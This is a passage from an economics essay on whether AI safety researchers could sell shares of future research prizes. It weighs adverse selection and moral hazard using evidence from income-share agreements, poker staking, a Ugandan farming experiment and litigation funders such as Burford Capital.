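Mumford's own survey doesn't settle the matter. According to the text, those who signed expected starting salaries about $3,000 lower, so selection would explain most of the gap, but the accompanying table shows a difference of only about $500. The salary result comes from 182 graduates, and it was no longer statistically significant when Mumford also matched them on their survey answers. Purdue is decent evidence that careful pricing can prevent the most obvious kinds of selection, but weak evidence about other kinds.

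The way the contract is described may also affect who signs. Balakrishnan, Bettinger and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Higher Education Insurance*, gave 2,776 students, many of them working adults, a hypothetical choice between an income share agreement and a federal loan with payments tied to income. The two had the same expected cost. Half the students read a description that stressed the protection against low income, which raised the share choosing the agreement by about 10 percentage points, or 43%. Students who expected to earn little were more likely to choose it, but uncertainty about finding work didn't predict the choice. Stressing the insurance could improve the pool of sellers if it also attracts people with average or good prospects, but would worsen the pool if it appeals mainly to people who expect to fail.

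Even a good pool can deteriorate if the best people can leave. Yale University ran an income-based plan from 1971 to 1978, and about 3,300 students joined. Members of each cohort were to pay a share of their income until they had cleared the cohort's joint debt, or for 35 years. But at graduation any student could leave by paying 150% of what they had received. Students who expected high incomes had good reason to leave, and those who stayed then had to cover the low earners without their help. Yale bailed out the plan in 1999.

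An exit like this would hurt claims on research prizes even more, because a few large prizes would probably bring in most of the money. Suppose an investor buys ten whole claims at $10,000 each, and one researcher later wins $200,000, doubling the investor's money. If that researcher had foreseen the prize and bought the claim back for 150% of the purchase price, the investor would have received $15,000 and lost $85,000. Purdue allowed no early exit but capped payments at 2.5 times the amount advanced. With that cap, the ten claims would return $25,000.

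### How litigation funders choose cases

Companies that fund lawsuits have the same problem, since a plaintiff may know that the case is weak, and they deal with it by turning people away. Avraham and Sebok (2018), in *An Empirical Investigation of Third Party Consumer Litigation Funding*, obtained the records of one of the largest American firms that advance money to individual plaintiffs, most of whom had been in car accidents. The firm declined 52% of 111,982 cases. It closed 31% without a full review and rejected another 21% after one, which was 30% of the cases it reviewed in full.

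The firm recorded the injuries and treatment, checked the defendant's insurance cover and the insurer's rating, and estimated what the case was worth. It could also ask for police and hospital reports. The median time from first contact to funding was ten days. Often a lawyer had already screened the plaintiff by deciding whether to take the case.

Avraham and Sebok couldn't tell whether the rejected cases were weaker, because the records didn't show how those lawsuits ended. There was also some selection in the other direction, since about 16% of the plaintiffs who received an offer refused it. Some may have found another lender, but the three-researchers example suggests that people with strong cases would be among the most likely to refuse.

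An investor in alignment research would find this kind of checking harder. There is no equivalent of a police report to show whether an experiment worked, and the people best able to judge it are often the researcher's colleagues or competitors. Reviews would also be expensive relative to the price of the claim. If an expert review costs $2,000 and the investor funds 40% of applicants, as the litigation firm did, the investor spends $5,000 on reviews for each claim funded. That is more than 40% of the $12,000 that an investor would pay, on the terms used earlier, for a one in ten chance of a $500,000 prize.

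### What safety researchers know

Nobody appears to have measured private information among safety researchers, so any claims about it have to be inferred from evidence on students and plaintiffs. It is fairly safe to assume that researchers know whether their main experiment has repeatedly failed, whether they still believe in the approach, and whether they are applying for other jobs. They may also have heard that another team is about to publish the same result, or that the foundation most likely to pay has lost interest in the topic.

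But researchers may know less about their future rewards than students know about their future salaries. A student who has chosen nursing can look up what nurses earn. A researcher who hopes a foundation will buy a finished project in four years has to guess how well the method will work on AI systems that don't exist yet, and how much the judges will care. An investor who talks to funders every week might guess better. If neither side can predict the reward, the claim is risky but there is little adverse selection.

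Suppose three researchers have an average chance of 10% of winning the $500,000 prize, and each will accept 70% of what their own claim is worth. Investors know the average but not each researcher's own chance.

| Researchers' private chances of success | Who sells | Price of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| 7%, 10% and 13% | All three | $12,100 |
| 5%, 10% and 15% | The lower two | $9,000 |
| 1%, 5% and 24% | Only the lowest | $1,200 |

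The first row might describe people at the start of a project, and the last row the same people two years in, when one has a promising result and another has nothing. This suggests that investors should buy early and be cautious about anyone who decides to sell halfway through, although an honest researcher may have run out of money.

Overconfidence makes a sale harder even when the researcher has no secrets. When Herbst and Hendren took students' optimistic salary forecasts at face value, they estimated that only 22% would accept a fair price even from an investor who knew everything they did. A researcher who sincerely believes they have a 30% chance of success, when the real chance is 10%, will think almost any sensible offer is far too low. The people willing to sell would then include the better judges of their own work as well as those with something to hide.

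Adverse selection is a greater risk for buyers when sellers keep their reasons for doubting a claim's value private. Thomas Kwa offered to sell shares in future prizes while doubting that the prizes would ever come. But Kwa's reasons were about how future societies would behave, and Kwa argued for them in public, so Oliver Habryka could read them and disagree.

Many sellers in this field would also care whether the money did any good. Someone who took a safety job for moral reasons may be unwilling to sell a donor a claim on a project they know has failed, and the field is small enough that others would hear about it. These are reasons to expect less abuse than in a market of strangers, though they would weaken if the market grew and attracted people who were mainly interested in money.

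Charitable buyers could also keep a market going at a loss. In Herbst and Hendren's estimates, an investor who paid the median student's minimum price would lose about 27 cents on each dollar. A commercial fund would leave the market, but a donor who would otherwise have made grants might accept that loss, because grants return no money. The donor would still care about which researchers offered to sell, since weak claims would mostly come from projects that were unlikely to help.

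### The pull of AI companies

The researchers with the best prospects can often take well-paid jobs at AI companies instead. Anthropic's 2025 job advertisements for alignment researchers typically offered salaries above $300,000, not including shares in the company. In June 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Few safety researchers will get such an offer, but even the advertised salaries are far more than most people earn from an independent research grant.

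Suppose a researcher has a job offer of $350,000 a year, and an investor will pay $100,000 for half of the claim on a year's independent work. The researcher keeps the other half, which is also worth $100,000 to the investor, but a researcher who values it at 70% of that would count it as $70,000. Working independently would then be worth $170,000 to them financially, so they would turn the job down only if they valued the freedom at another $180,000 a year or more. Some people would, perhaps because they object to working for an AI company or want to study something that no company will pay for. Freedom would be the market's main attraction for them.

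When a claim covers all of a researcher's income, the researcher may know about a job offer that the investor doesn't. Over ten years, a 5% claim would pay $175,000 if the researcher joined a company at $350,000 a year, but $40,000 if they earned $80,000 a year. An investor who thinks half the sellers will join a company might value the average claim at $107,500 before any discount for time. At that price, a researcher who already has the company offer won't sell unless they are desperate for cash, while one who has just failed their last interview will gladly sell. As the investor realizes this, they lower their price towards $40,000.

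With a claim on one project, the investor's worry is instead that a researcher who has secretly accepted another job will sell the claim and then abandon the project. The contract could require sellers to disclose any job offers and to return some of the money if they leave within a year. But it would be hard to stop a seller from losing interest while technically staying.

A researcher without a job offer may still be strong, because companies have limited places and their own priorities, and some good candidates can't get a visa or won't move to San Francisco. A declined offer is much more informative than the lack of one. It shows that people with access to good evidence wanted to hire the researcher, who gave up a lot of money to continue the project. An investor could reasonably pay more for a claim if the seller can produce the offer letter.

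### Track records, pools and retained shares

Public records would reduce sellers' advantage, but probably wouldn't remove it. Without using other information about the students, Herbst and Hendren estimated that the average student's survey answers predicted pay at least $5,256 higher than the average for students with lower predicted pay. The gap fell to $4,319 when they compared only students with similar courses and colleges, and to $2,691 when they added school results, demographic details and parents' finances. So an investor with all this information would still have faced about half of the original gap.

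Investors could learn a lot about a safety researcher's ability from papers, code, and references from supervisors, but much less about whether the current project had stalled. They could also ask to see failed experiments or talk to a collaborator who isn't selling. Track records are least useful for judging newcomers, who have none and are often the ones who can't get a grant. Investors who relied heavily on track records would mostly back people whom foundations already know.

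A small pool could help newcomers if its members joined before they knew how their projects would turn out. If the three researchers from the first example signed up at the start, each would be equally likely to end up with the $20,000, $40,000 or $90,000 claim. Each would expect $50,000 and accept as little as 70% of that, or $35,000. An investor could offer each of the three $45,000 and expect to make $15,000 in total. A training programme could arrange this for a whole intake, with everyone selling the same small share on the first day.

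The pool would have to include nearly everyone, and nobody could have a cheap way out, or it would fail as Yale's did. People who already had a strong result would still be reluctant to join. A group that chose its own members might do better than one an investor put together, because researchers often know which of their friends are doing good work. The Grameen Bank in Bangladesh used this idea when it lent to groups of five borrowers who had picked each other. It might work for safety researchers, but friends could also share blind spots or agree to keep quiet about a failing project.

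Researchers could also show confidence by keeping most of the claim. The litigation firm advanced only about 7% of what it thought a case was worth, so its clients had a lot to lose if the case was bad. But keeping a large share is convincing only if researchers with weaker claims wouldn't do the same. In the earlier market, where the lower two researchers each sell for $30,000, the $40,000 researcher could pretend to be the best one if investors valued any claim at $90,000 when its owner sold only a small slice. By selling 4%, they would get $3,600 in cash and keep a share that they value at about $26,900. The total of about $30,500 is more than the $30,000 they would get by selling honestly. If they could sell only 3%, they would do better to sell honestly. The best researcher can therefore prove their confidence by selling about 3% of the claim, but this raises only about $2,700.

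Selling 7% of a claim may raise enough for an injured plaintiff who needs help with a few months' bills, since the litigation firm's median advance was only $2,250. A researcher usually needs a salary, and raising $50,000 from a 7% share would require a claim worth more than $700,000. Most researchers would have to sell a much larger share, and investors would have to rely on other evidence that the claim was good.

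## How selling a share changes the work

Even a researcher with a strong claim has less reason to work on it after selling a share. A simple economic model of this moral hazard shows why selling a small share does little harm but selling a large one can do a lot.

### A model of effort

Suppose each month of hard work adds $10,000 to the reward a researcher can expect. The work also costs them something, in tiredness and in other things they could have done, and each month costs more than the one before. If R is the reward per unit of effort e, and c measures how quickly the cost rises, the total cost is ce²/2. A researcher who has sold a share s of the reward is left with

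(1 − s)Re − ce²/2

A researcher who has sold a share s of the reward does best to keep working until a little more work would cost them as much as it brought in, which happens after e = (1 − s)R/c months. Here R is the expected reward per month of work, and c is how much the monthly cost of working rises with each month worked. If R is $10,000 and c is $1,000, a researcher who has sold nothing works for ten months. The expected reward is $100,000 and the work costs them $50,000, leaving a surplus of $50,000. Selling a share s lowers the surplus by s²R²/(2c).

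| Share sold | Months of work | Expected reward | Surplus | Surplus lost | Investor's part of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | $100,000 | $50,000 | None | None |
| 20% | 8 | $80,000 | $48,000 | 4% | $16,000 |
| 50% | 5 | $50,000 | $37,500 | 25% | $25,000 |
| 80% | 2 | $20,000 | $18,000 | 64% | $16,000 |

A small sale does little harm because the researcher drops the least worthwhile months first. After selling 20%, they skip the ninth and tenth months, which would have brought in only slightly more than they cost. After selling half, they also skip the sixth, seventh and eighth, which would have been well worth working.

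An investor who foresees this will pay no more for 80% of the claim than for 20%. Even if the investor applies no discount for the wait, the researcher can't raise more than $25,000, whatever share they sell.

The 4% loss counts only the researcher and the investor, but safety research should benefit other people too. If each month of work is worth $20,000 to the world, while the reward still rises by only $10,000, selling 20% reduces the total surplus of $150,000 by $22,000, or about 15%. The smaller project is still far better than none, which may be the alternative for a researcher who can't get a grant.

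### Poker players who sold shares of their prizes

The model assumes that effort falls in proportion to the share sold, but real people might respond more or less strongly. The closest test comes from staking, in which investors pay part of a poker player's entry fee in return for a share of any prize. Madonia and Smith (2016), in *My Future or Our Future?*, followed 97 players who sold shares through internet forums and staking sites. Between May 2009 and December 2010, these players entered 96,371 online tournaments and sold shares in 3,097 of them, on average just over half of the prize. Most of the prize money went to a few entrants, and most entrants won nothing.

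Madonia and Smith compared each player's results after selling a share with the same player's results in tournaments with similar entry fees where they kept the whole prize. After a sale, the player's return on the entry fee was 58 percentage points lower, about as large as the gap between professionals and amateurs at the World Series of Poker. Players won a prize about as often as before, but their chance of winning at least ten times the entry fee fell by almost 40%, while their chance of winning up to three times the fee rose by 16%.

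Tournaments lasted more than eight hours on average, so one explanation is that players concentrated long enough to reach the prizes and then faded. Madonia and Smith also suggest that players may have done just enough to send their investors some money, because they wanted to sell shares again. A researcher who wanted to sell shares again might likewise settle for a modest paper that pleases investors instead of risking another year on something better.

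The investors don't seem to have allowed for any of this. In the average staked tournament, the prize money came to 12% less than the entry fee, and players typically charged a markup of 15% on the shares. An investor who put the same amount into every tournament on those terms would have got back about 76 cents on the dollar. The players' advertisements linked to their past results, but the players had earned most of those results while keeping the whole prize. A researcher's track record could mislead investors in the same way.

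Selection could also explain the poker results, because players might have sold shares in the tournaments they expected to go badly. *All-In or checked-out?* (Madonia and Smith, 2019), the published version of the study, attributes about 20% of the decline to players selling shares in tournaments with stronger opponents, and the rest to weaker incentives.

That attribution is plausible but uncertain, because nobody measured the players' effort. Players who knew they were tired or distracted might have been more eager to sell, and the data on opponents wouldn't show it. When the working paper looked only at the period between each player's first and last sale, returns were still about 50 points lower after a sale, but the margin of error was wide enough to include zero. The fall in large wins was still clear in that period.

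Another test in the working paper used the fact that players often sold less than they had asked to sell. Among players who had asked to sell the same amount, those who sold less, and so kept more of any prize, tended to do better. This supports the incentive explanation, because players with unsold shares should have done worse if investors had simply avoided the worst bets. But the result is only weakly significant and comes from 2,306 tournaments, a small sample.

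Madonia and Smith expected people in other settings to reduce their effort too, though perhaps by less where rewards are less concentrated at the top. Research rewards may be at least as concentrated as poker prizes, so concentration gives no obvious reason to expect a smaller effect among researchers. A better reason to expect one is that research takes months and colleagues can often see whether someone is working, while nobody can see how closely an online poker player is watching the table.

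If the poker pattern carried over, losing large wins would matter much more than gaining small ones. Suppose 100 projects would normally produce two breakthroughs worth $1 million each and ten modest results worth $50,000 each. With 40% fewer breakthroughs and 16% more modest results, the expected output would be 1.2 breakthroughs and 11.6 modest results. The researchers would publish slightly more, but the total value of their work would fall from $2.5 million to about $1.8 million. A funder who judged the market by counting papers would miss this loss.

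### Farmers who kept more of the harvest

An experiment with farmers in Uganda avoids the problem of selection because the larger share was assigned at random. In *Moral Hazard*, Burchardi, Gulesci and colleagues worked with BRAC, a development organisation that leased plots of land to 304 women from poor backgrounds. All the women agreed to hand over half of their crop. After they had signed, the researchers randomly assigned their villages to three groups. Women in the first group kept 75% of the crop instead. Those in the second kept half but would also get a cash payment at harvest. Those in the third kept half, with no extra payment.

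The women who kept 75% produced about 60% more than those who kept half. Their share was 50% larger, so the effort model would predict a 50% increase in output, well within the experiment's margin of error of roughly 20% to 97%. They used more than twice as much fertiliser, bought more tools, and planted more maize, tomatoes and peanuts, which depend more on rain than beans do. Burchardi and colleagues calculated that the extra inputs and the greater risk-taking each accounted for about half of the increase.

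The cash payment had no significant effect on output, so the women probably grew more because they kept more of the harvest, not because they were better off. The evidence is less clear for the women who were promised a fixed sum with no element of chance. They produced about 19% more than the group with neither benefit, but the experiment was too small to rule out either no effect or a substantial one. Many of the women also left before the second season, though the main result held under pessimistic assumptions about those who left.

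For a researcher, the equivalents of fertiliser and tomatoes might be more computing time and an ambitious experiment that will probably fail. Someone who keeps more of the reward has more reason to buy the computing time and try the experiment. But a researcher who sells a share also gets cash at the start, which makes failure easier to bear. The Ugandan women with a guaranteed payment took slightly more risk than those without one, so the cash from a sale might offset some of the caution caused by giving up part of the reward.

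Landlords' income fell by 20% under the more productive contract, according to Bocconi University's *Field experiment finds simple change could boost agricultural productivity 60*, because a quarter of the larger harvest was less than half of the smaller one. An investor who holds half of a research claim would likewise have no financial reason to give any of it back for nothing.

The researcher could offer to buy back part of the share. In the earlier example, cutting the investor's share from 50% to 25% would cost the investor about $6,000 and gain the researcher about $16,000, so both could benefit at a price in between. But the researcher sold the share because they had no money. They could promise the investor a fixed sum out of any later reward, but the investor would want more than $6,000 to make up for the risk that no reward ever comes.

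Capping the investor's total payout would let the researcher keep most of a very large reward without a later deal. If an investor paid $10,000 for half a claim and could receive at most $25,000, a researcher who won $500,000 would keep $475,000. But investors who count on one large payout to cover their losses on other claims would pay much less for a capped claim.

### When an investor wants control

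The investors in poker tournaments just waited for their money. Litigation funders sometimes want more say in the case, as the American food distributor Sysco discovered when it sued meat producers for allegedly fixing prices. Burford Capital, the largest litigation funder, began paying for the lawsuits in 2019 and provided about $140 million.

Burford was originally meant to be a passive investor in Sysco's lawsuits, according to the Daily Journal's *A glimpse into the secret world of litigation funding agreements*. Sysco controlled the lawsuits but had agreed not to transfer any of its legal claims. In January 2021 it began transferring some to its customers without Burford's consent. The two companies later amended their contract to bar Sysco from accepting a settlement without Burford's written consent, which Burford could not unreasonably withhold.

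In 2022 Sysco and one of the producers, Pilgrim's Pride, agreed in principle to settle for $50 million. Burford thought this was too little. It went to arbitration and in December 2022 won an order that stopped Sysco from signing, according to *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a federal appeals court opinion (Hamilton, 2026). Sysco complained that it had to keep fighting important suppliers against its will. In June 2023 Sysco gave up and transferred its claims to a company Burford had set up.

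Sysco had also fired its law firm, which represented Burford in other matters, after hearing allegations that the firm had advised Burford on blocking the settlements. In *In re Pork Antitrust Litigation* (2024), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota refused to let Burford's company replace Sysco as plaintiff in the pork and beef cases, partly because an investor interested only in profit could then override the decisions of the company that had sued. A judge in Illinois allowed the same change in the chicken case.

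The appeals court ruled for Burford's company in February 2026. It held that Sysco and Pilgrim's had never made a binding deal, because they had left important terms open. Judge Nancy Maldonado agreed with the result but wrote separately that Burford had "turned the courtroom into a trading floor". In October 2026, four years after the attempted settlement, Law360's *Spoliation Silence Should End Price-Fixing Claims, Court Told* reported that chicken producers were asking the court to bar Burford's companies from pursuing the claims because, the producers alleged, those companies had destroyed evidence.

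Burford Capital responded to criticism of its dispute with Sysco by saying that its standard contract leaves clients in control and that Sysco had broken the agreement. Burford had a real grievance, since a client who gives away parts of a claim reduces what the funder can collect. According to *What litigation funders can learn about settlement rights*, Burford also argued that a large company with good lawyers should be free to sell the right to settle, while Sysco argued that a funder's veto over settlements was against public policy.

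One dispute can't show how often funders interfere. But Burford got its veto after the relationship had gone wrong, so an investor who is passive at the start may not stay that way. A researcher who misses a deadline or needs more money halfway through might have to offer similar rights.

A funder and a client can also disagree about a settlement without either behaving badly. Suppose a defendant offers $50 million, and a trial would bring a 40% chance of $150 million. The trial is worth $60 million on average, so a funder with dozens of cases may prefer it. A client with one case may prefer the certain $50 million, especially if it wants to keep buying from the defendant.

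### What the holders of research claims might want

Researchers decide when to stop, what to publish and which results to pursue. Suppose a researcher has spent a year on a method for detecting deception in AI models and finds that it fails on the newest ones. Publishing the failure quickly would save other teams time and might keep a company from relying on the method. But it probably wouldn't win a prize, so the holder of the claim would rather the researcher spent six more months trying to fix the method, or wrote about the older models it worked on.

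A holder might also want results kept secret. If two teams are competing for the same prize, sharing an early result helps the field but may help the other team win. A holder hoping to resell the claim would prefer bad news to stay private until after the sale.

If the reward is most likely to come from a foundation with a favourite approach to alignment, investors will want work that fits that approach. Grant applicants already tailor their work to funders, so the market might not make this much worse. But grantees already have the money and can follow the evidence, while researchers hoping for a reward have to consider the judges' tastes until the end. In the worst case, investors might push for a harmful project if someone would pay for it.

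Some buyers could have motives unrelated to the reward. Steinitz (2011), in *Whose Claim Is This Anyway?*, imagines a Chinese state fund that pays for a lawsuit against an American military technology firm and obtains the firm's confidential documents through the case. An AI company could similarly buy a claim on research into flaws in its own models. It might accept a $50,000 loss on the claim if owning it let the company see the findings early or delay their publication.

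The simplest protection is a contract that gives investors a share of the money but no say over the research. New York passed a law along these lines for people who sell shares of their lawsuits, due to take effect in June 2026. It restricts funders' influence over strategy and settlements and limits them to 25% of what the plaintiff recovers (Zolner and Fronk, 2026, *A Litigation Funding Postmortem*). In the effort model, selling 25% of a research claim would lower the surplus by only about 6%. Researchers could also sell to several small investors, as poker players often did, so that no single investor has much influence.

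Investors would still need some protection from the researcher. A foundation that admired the finished work might offer the researcher a well-paid job instead of a prize, and the researcher would have a strong reason to accept, because the investors would get none of the salary. The women in Uganda faced a similar temptation to understate their harvests, so Burchardi and colleagues sent surveyors to measure the crops before they were picked. A research contract could give investors a share of anything the researcher received in place of the reward, while leaving every decision about the work to the researcher.

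Even then, a researcher who hoped to sell another claim next year would find it hard to ignore an investor's advice. Grantmakers have the same kind of influence over people who will need another grant. But a grantmaker who cares about safety should be glad to learn that a method doesn't work, while an investor in the method loses money.

### Researchers who care about the outcome

One reply to these worries is that people who choose safety research for moral reasons won't work less just because they have sold part of a prize. This reply has some merit, and the effort model can easily include it. If v is the value a researcher puts on each month's progress for its own sake, they will work for ((1 − s)R + v)/c months. After selling half the claim, someone who values a month's progress at $40,000, besides the $10,000 it adds to the reward, would work only 10% less, while someone who values it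 at $10,000 would work 25% less.

Researchers' career choices give a rough idea of v. A person who turns down a company salary of $350,000 to live on $100,000 gives up about $21,000 a month. If they do so only because they value progress on their own project, selling half of the claim would reduce their effort by about 16%. But they may also do so partly because they like choosing their own hours or dislike AI companies, and neither reason would make them work harder.

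Motivation can also vary within a project. A researcher may love looking for a new idea but hate checking it on a fourth model, cleaning up the code and answering reviewers. Other people often can't use the work until those last steps are done, and a researcher who expects to keep most of a large prize might be more willing to do them. The poker players presumably liked poker, but they still won fewer of the largest prizes when they had sold a share.

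Reputation gives researchers another reason to finish a project. If they sell a claim on that project alone, they give up part of its reward but keep the full benefit of a good paper when they next apply for a job. A claim on all their income takes some of that benefit too, though such claims are usually for a much smaller percentage. In the model, selling 5% of all income would reduce effort by 5% and the surplus by only 0.25%.

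If researchers hardly respond to money, as a defender of the market might argue, selling a share does little harm, but a prize also does little to make them work harder or choose better projects. The case for the market would then depend mostly on whether investors are good at choosing projects.

Money might also weaken a researcher's moral motive. In laboratory experiments since the 1970s, psychologists have often found that people paid for a task they enjoy spend less time on it once the payments stop, though psychologists still disagree about how large and general the effect is. Nobody seems to have tested this on safety researchers who sold shares of their rewards. A researcher who thinks of a project as a duty might start to think of it as a deal with investors, and work less hard if the reward looked unlikely.

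A researcher's concern for safety would probably do more to protect the content of their research than to maintain their effort. A researcher who thinks a finding could prevent harm has a strong reason to publish it even if the investors lose money. But the same concern could make them accept bad terms. Someone who is convinced their project is urgent and has two months of savings left might give an investor the right to approve publication because they would otherwise have to abandon the work.

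## What the resale of a lawsuit shows about pricing a claim

An investor who can't wait years for a reward could sell the claim, and each sale would show outsiders a price for it. Investors have rarely resold single claims as uncertain as a research prize. Burford Capital, the litigation funder in the Sysco dispute, did so several times with its claim on a lawsuit against Argentina. At its peak, the lawsuit had won a judgment of $16.1 billion.

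### From €15 million to $16.1 billion and back

Argentina privatised its state oil company, YPF, in 1993. To reassure investors, it put a rule in YPF's bylaws that anyone who took control of the company, including the government, had to offer to buy out the other shareholders. In 2012 Argentina seized 51% of YPF and made no offer. The Petersen companies, which had bought about a quarter of YPF with borrowed money, lost their dividends, defaulted on the loans and became insolvent in Spain. A Burford subsidiary then paid €15 million for their right to sue, according to SGR Law's *Second Circuit Vacates US$16.1 Billion Petersen Judgment Against Argentina* (2026). Burford would get 70% of any recovery and Petersen 30%.

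That price implied a value of about €21 million for the whole recovery, though Burford also took on the cost of the lawsuit. An insolvent company with no money for lawyers can't easily hold out for a higher price, and neither can a researcher with two months of savings.

Burford soon began to resell its 70%. It sold a quarter of this entitlement in 2016 and 2017 for about $106 million, at valuations of $400–440 million for the whole. In June 2018 it sold another 3.75% for $30 million, valuing the whole at $800 million (Burford Capital, 2019). It used the money to expand its stake in a related lawsuit by Eton Park, an investment fund that had also held YPF shares and was closing down. Burford paid the fund $21 million for a further 70% of whatever that lawsuit brought in. A few weeks later an appeals court let the Petersen case go ahead in the United States, and in 2019 Burford sold 10% of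 its Petersen entitlement for $100 million, valuing the whole at $1 billion. In total, it had raised $236 million from more than a third of its interest, mostly from large hedge funds (Bloomberg Law, *Burford CEO Says YPF Partial Secondary Sale Still a Possibility*, 2025).

In September 2023 Judge Loretta Preska, in New York, ordered Argentina to pay $16.1 billion, of which about $14.4 billion was for Petersen. On 27 March 2026 an appeals court reversed this by two votes to one, and Burford's shares lost roughly half their value. Burford Capital (2026) pointed out that nobody disputed Argentina's violation of the bylaws. But the majority held that Argentine law didn't allow shareholders to sue each other for damages over bylaws, and that the country's expropriation law would have blocked the claim anyway.

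The appeals court refused to rehear the case. The plaintiffs petitioned the US Supreme Court on 30 September, the last day allowed, according to Punto Biz's *Juicio YPF* (2026). On 19 October, Preska voided the judgment and closed the case but left the petition open, according to The Rio Times' *YPF Case Closed as Judge Voids US$16.1B Ruling* (2026).

In early December the Supreme Court had still not decided whether to hear the case. The attorneys general of 15 US states and territories support the petition, according to Perfil's *Juicio por YPF* (2026), and Argentina filed its opposition on 2 December. The court turns down most petitions, and Burford Capital (2026) was more hopeful about arbitration under investment treaties, where it filed a claim for $14.4 billion in mid-September. Such arbitrations usually take five to ten years, according to Perfil's *Argentina le pidió a la Corte de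 EE.UU. que no revise* (2026), so someone who bought a share of the lawsuit in 2017 might not know what it was worth until the 2030s.

### Who gained and who lost

Burford has made money from a lawsuit that has so far won its clients nothing. Even if it receives nothing more from YPF, the $236 million has left it with a profit of more than $100 million, according to Burford Capital's *Burford Reports 1Q26 Financial Results* (2026). The buyers can't ask for their money back, and Petersen has kept its €15 million.

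The table follows a 3.75% slice of Burford's Petersen entitlement, the size Burford sold in 2018. The last two rows use the values in Burford Capital's *2Q26 Quarterly Report* (2026) for the stake Burford had kept. Both figures are upper limits because that stake also includes the Eton Park claim.

| Date | Basis for the value | Value of the slice |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | Earlier sales | $15–16.5 million |
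| June 2018 | Actual price | $30 million |
| 2019 | Sale of a further 10% | $37.5 million |
| September 2023 | Full payment of the judgment, before legal costs | About $380 million |
| December 2025 | Burford's accounts | At most $103 million |
| June 2026 | Burford's accounts | At most $6 million |

Buyers who still hold their slices have probably lost most of their money, unless the Supreme Court or the arbitrators rule in their favor. But someone who bought at the $400 million valuation and sold at $1 billion would have received two and a half times what they paid, even though the claim had paid out nothing.

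Burford's own shareholders bore the largest loss. At the end of 2025 the YPF claims made up 43% of the value of the company's own cases but only 6% of the money it had spent on those cases. By June 2026 Burford had written its stake down from $1.69 billion to $101 million. The write-down was about $2.4 billion including outside investors' interests, and Burford lost $1.6 billion in the first quarter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Burford Says YPF Court Loss Caused $2.4 Billion Asset Drop* (2026). Burford also cancelled $124.5 million that it had provisionally set aside for employees' long-term bonuses.

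With hindsight, Burford should have sold more. In October 2025 its chief executive, Christopher Bogart, said it could still sell about 10% of its investment. Burford valued a tenth of the stake at $169 million that December and at $10 million by the following June. But selling more might have made buyers wonder why a funder that knew the case so well wanted to get out, and Burford's large remaining stake gave them a good reason to trust it.

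A claim is harder to sell after bad news. Ben Smyth, who advises investors in legal claims, told Bloomberg Law that the publicity around the reversal could weaken Burford's position in any further sale (*Burford Capital's Court Loss Puts Focus on Financial Options*, 2026). A researcher whose main experiment had just failed publicly would have the same difficulty, so resale is most useful to people who sell while the outcome is still in doubt.

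### What the resale price meant

The buyers in 2018 were professional investors who could read the court filings, so their price was more informative than a casual guess. But it came from one sale of a small stake. Burford valued the investment on its books at less than $800 million at the time. It treats resale prices as a "key valuation input", but there is no active market to check them against.

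The price also combined several guesses that an outsider can't separate. Suppose the 2018 buyers expected a win to bring them $380 million in eight years. Paying $30 million implied about a one in three chance of winning if they wanted a return of 20% a year, and almost two in three if they wanted 30%. A researcher who saw a claim on their work sell for $30,000 would have the same trouble telling whether investors doubted the research, doubted the payer or had better uses for their money.

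The reversal doesn't prove that the buyers paid too much. Someone who pays $30 million for a one in three chance of $380 million will usually lose, and may still have made a sensible investment. To judge the prices, one would need to compare what investors paid for many claims with how those claims later turned out.

### How funders value a case

A litigation funder has to estimate the chance of winning, the damages, how long the case will take and whether the loser will pay. The buyer of a research claim has to estimate much the same things. The funder may also have to check whether local rules against buying other people's lawsuits would void the contract.

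Burford initially values a case at what it paid for it, then changes the value when something happens in court. Suppose a funder spends $20 million on a case that would pay $100 million in three years if it won. At 6.7% a year, Burford's average discount rate in June 2026, the $100 million is worth about $82 million today. By valuing the case at its $20 million cost, the funder in effect deducts 76% of that $82 million for the risk of losing.

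Burford has set ranges for how much of this deduction to remove or add after each of more than 70 kinds of event. In June 2026, a win at trial removed an average of 57% of the deduction, and a win on appeal removed 69%. In the example, a trial win would reduce the deduction from 76% to 33% and raise the value of the case to about $55 million before the funder had received any money. The value of the YPF case grew in a similar way after the 2023 judgment. Burford admits that such estimates are "inherently subjective", but basing them on court events makes it harder for staff to raise a value out of optimism.

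Damages are often easier to estimate than the chance of winning. YPF's bylaws contained a formula for the price of the buyout offer that was never made, so the experts could argue about dates and interest rates instead of inventing a method. In other cases, experts might base the estimate on lost profits or the overcharge on a product.

The wait can matter almost as much. In June 2026 Burford expected its cases to take from six months to almost 14 years, with an average of 3.5 years. It calculated that if every case took a year longer, the portfolio, including outside investors' interests, would lose $257 million, or about 8% of its value. Interest on the YPF judgment partly made up for delay. A research prize normally earns no interest, so a $500,000 prize is still $500,000 if the committee takes three extra years to award it.

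Even a winner may not get paid. Companies that brought investment arbitrations against Argentina got a favourable result in 86% of resolved cases, Perfil reported, citing the Transnational Institute. But Argentina still hadn't paid a 2017 award over its seizure of the airline Aerolíneas Argentinas, and was asking the US Supreme Court to review a $390 million judgment enforcing it. Multiplying the $14.4 billion YPF claim by 86% would therefore give far too high a value. In June Burford valued all the funded interests in the YPF claims at $160 million, less than 2% of what those interests would receive from a full award.

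### Why a few cases bring in most of the profit

Most funded lawsuits settle. Burford has put its settlement rate at 74% and its loss rate at about 8%, according to Quartr's *Burford Capital (BUR) Investor Update summary* (2025). Settlements tend to bring modest profits, while a few cases return many times their cost. According to a summary of Burford Capital's *3Q26 and YTD26 Financial Results* (2026), Burford collected $64 million in late 2026 from a case it had taken on in 2015, a return of 12 times its money, which implies a cost of about $5 million.

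YPF was a more extreme example. At the end of 2025, it accounted for 77% of the gains that Burford had recorded on its own cases but not yet received. MarketBeat put the number of Burford's active cases at 237 the following spring. After the reversal, the unrealised gains on all of them fell from $2.05 billion to about $420 million. Burford's portfolio looked diversified by number of cases, but its value depended heavily on one judge's reading of Argentine law.

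If one claim in 50 is a huge winner, an investor with 20 claims has a 33% chance of owning at least one, while an investor with 150 has a 95% chance. Buyers can get exposure to that many claims by purchasing part of a whole portfolio. In December 2024 the funder Omni Bridgeway announced that Ares, an investment manager, was paying A$310 million for 70% of a new fund holding more than 150 of Omni's cases, though Ares still had to trust Omni's valuations of them.

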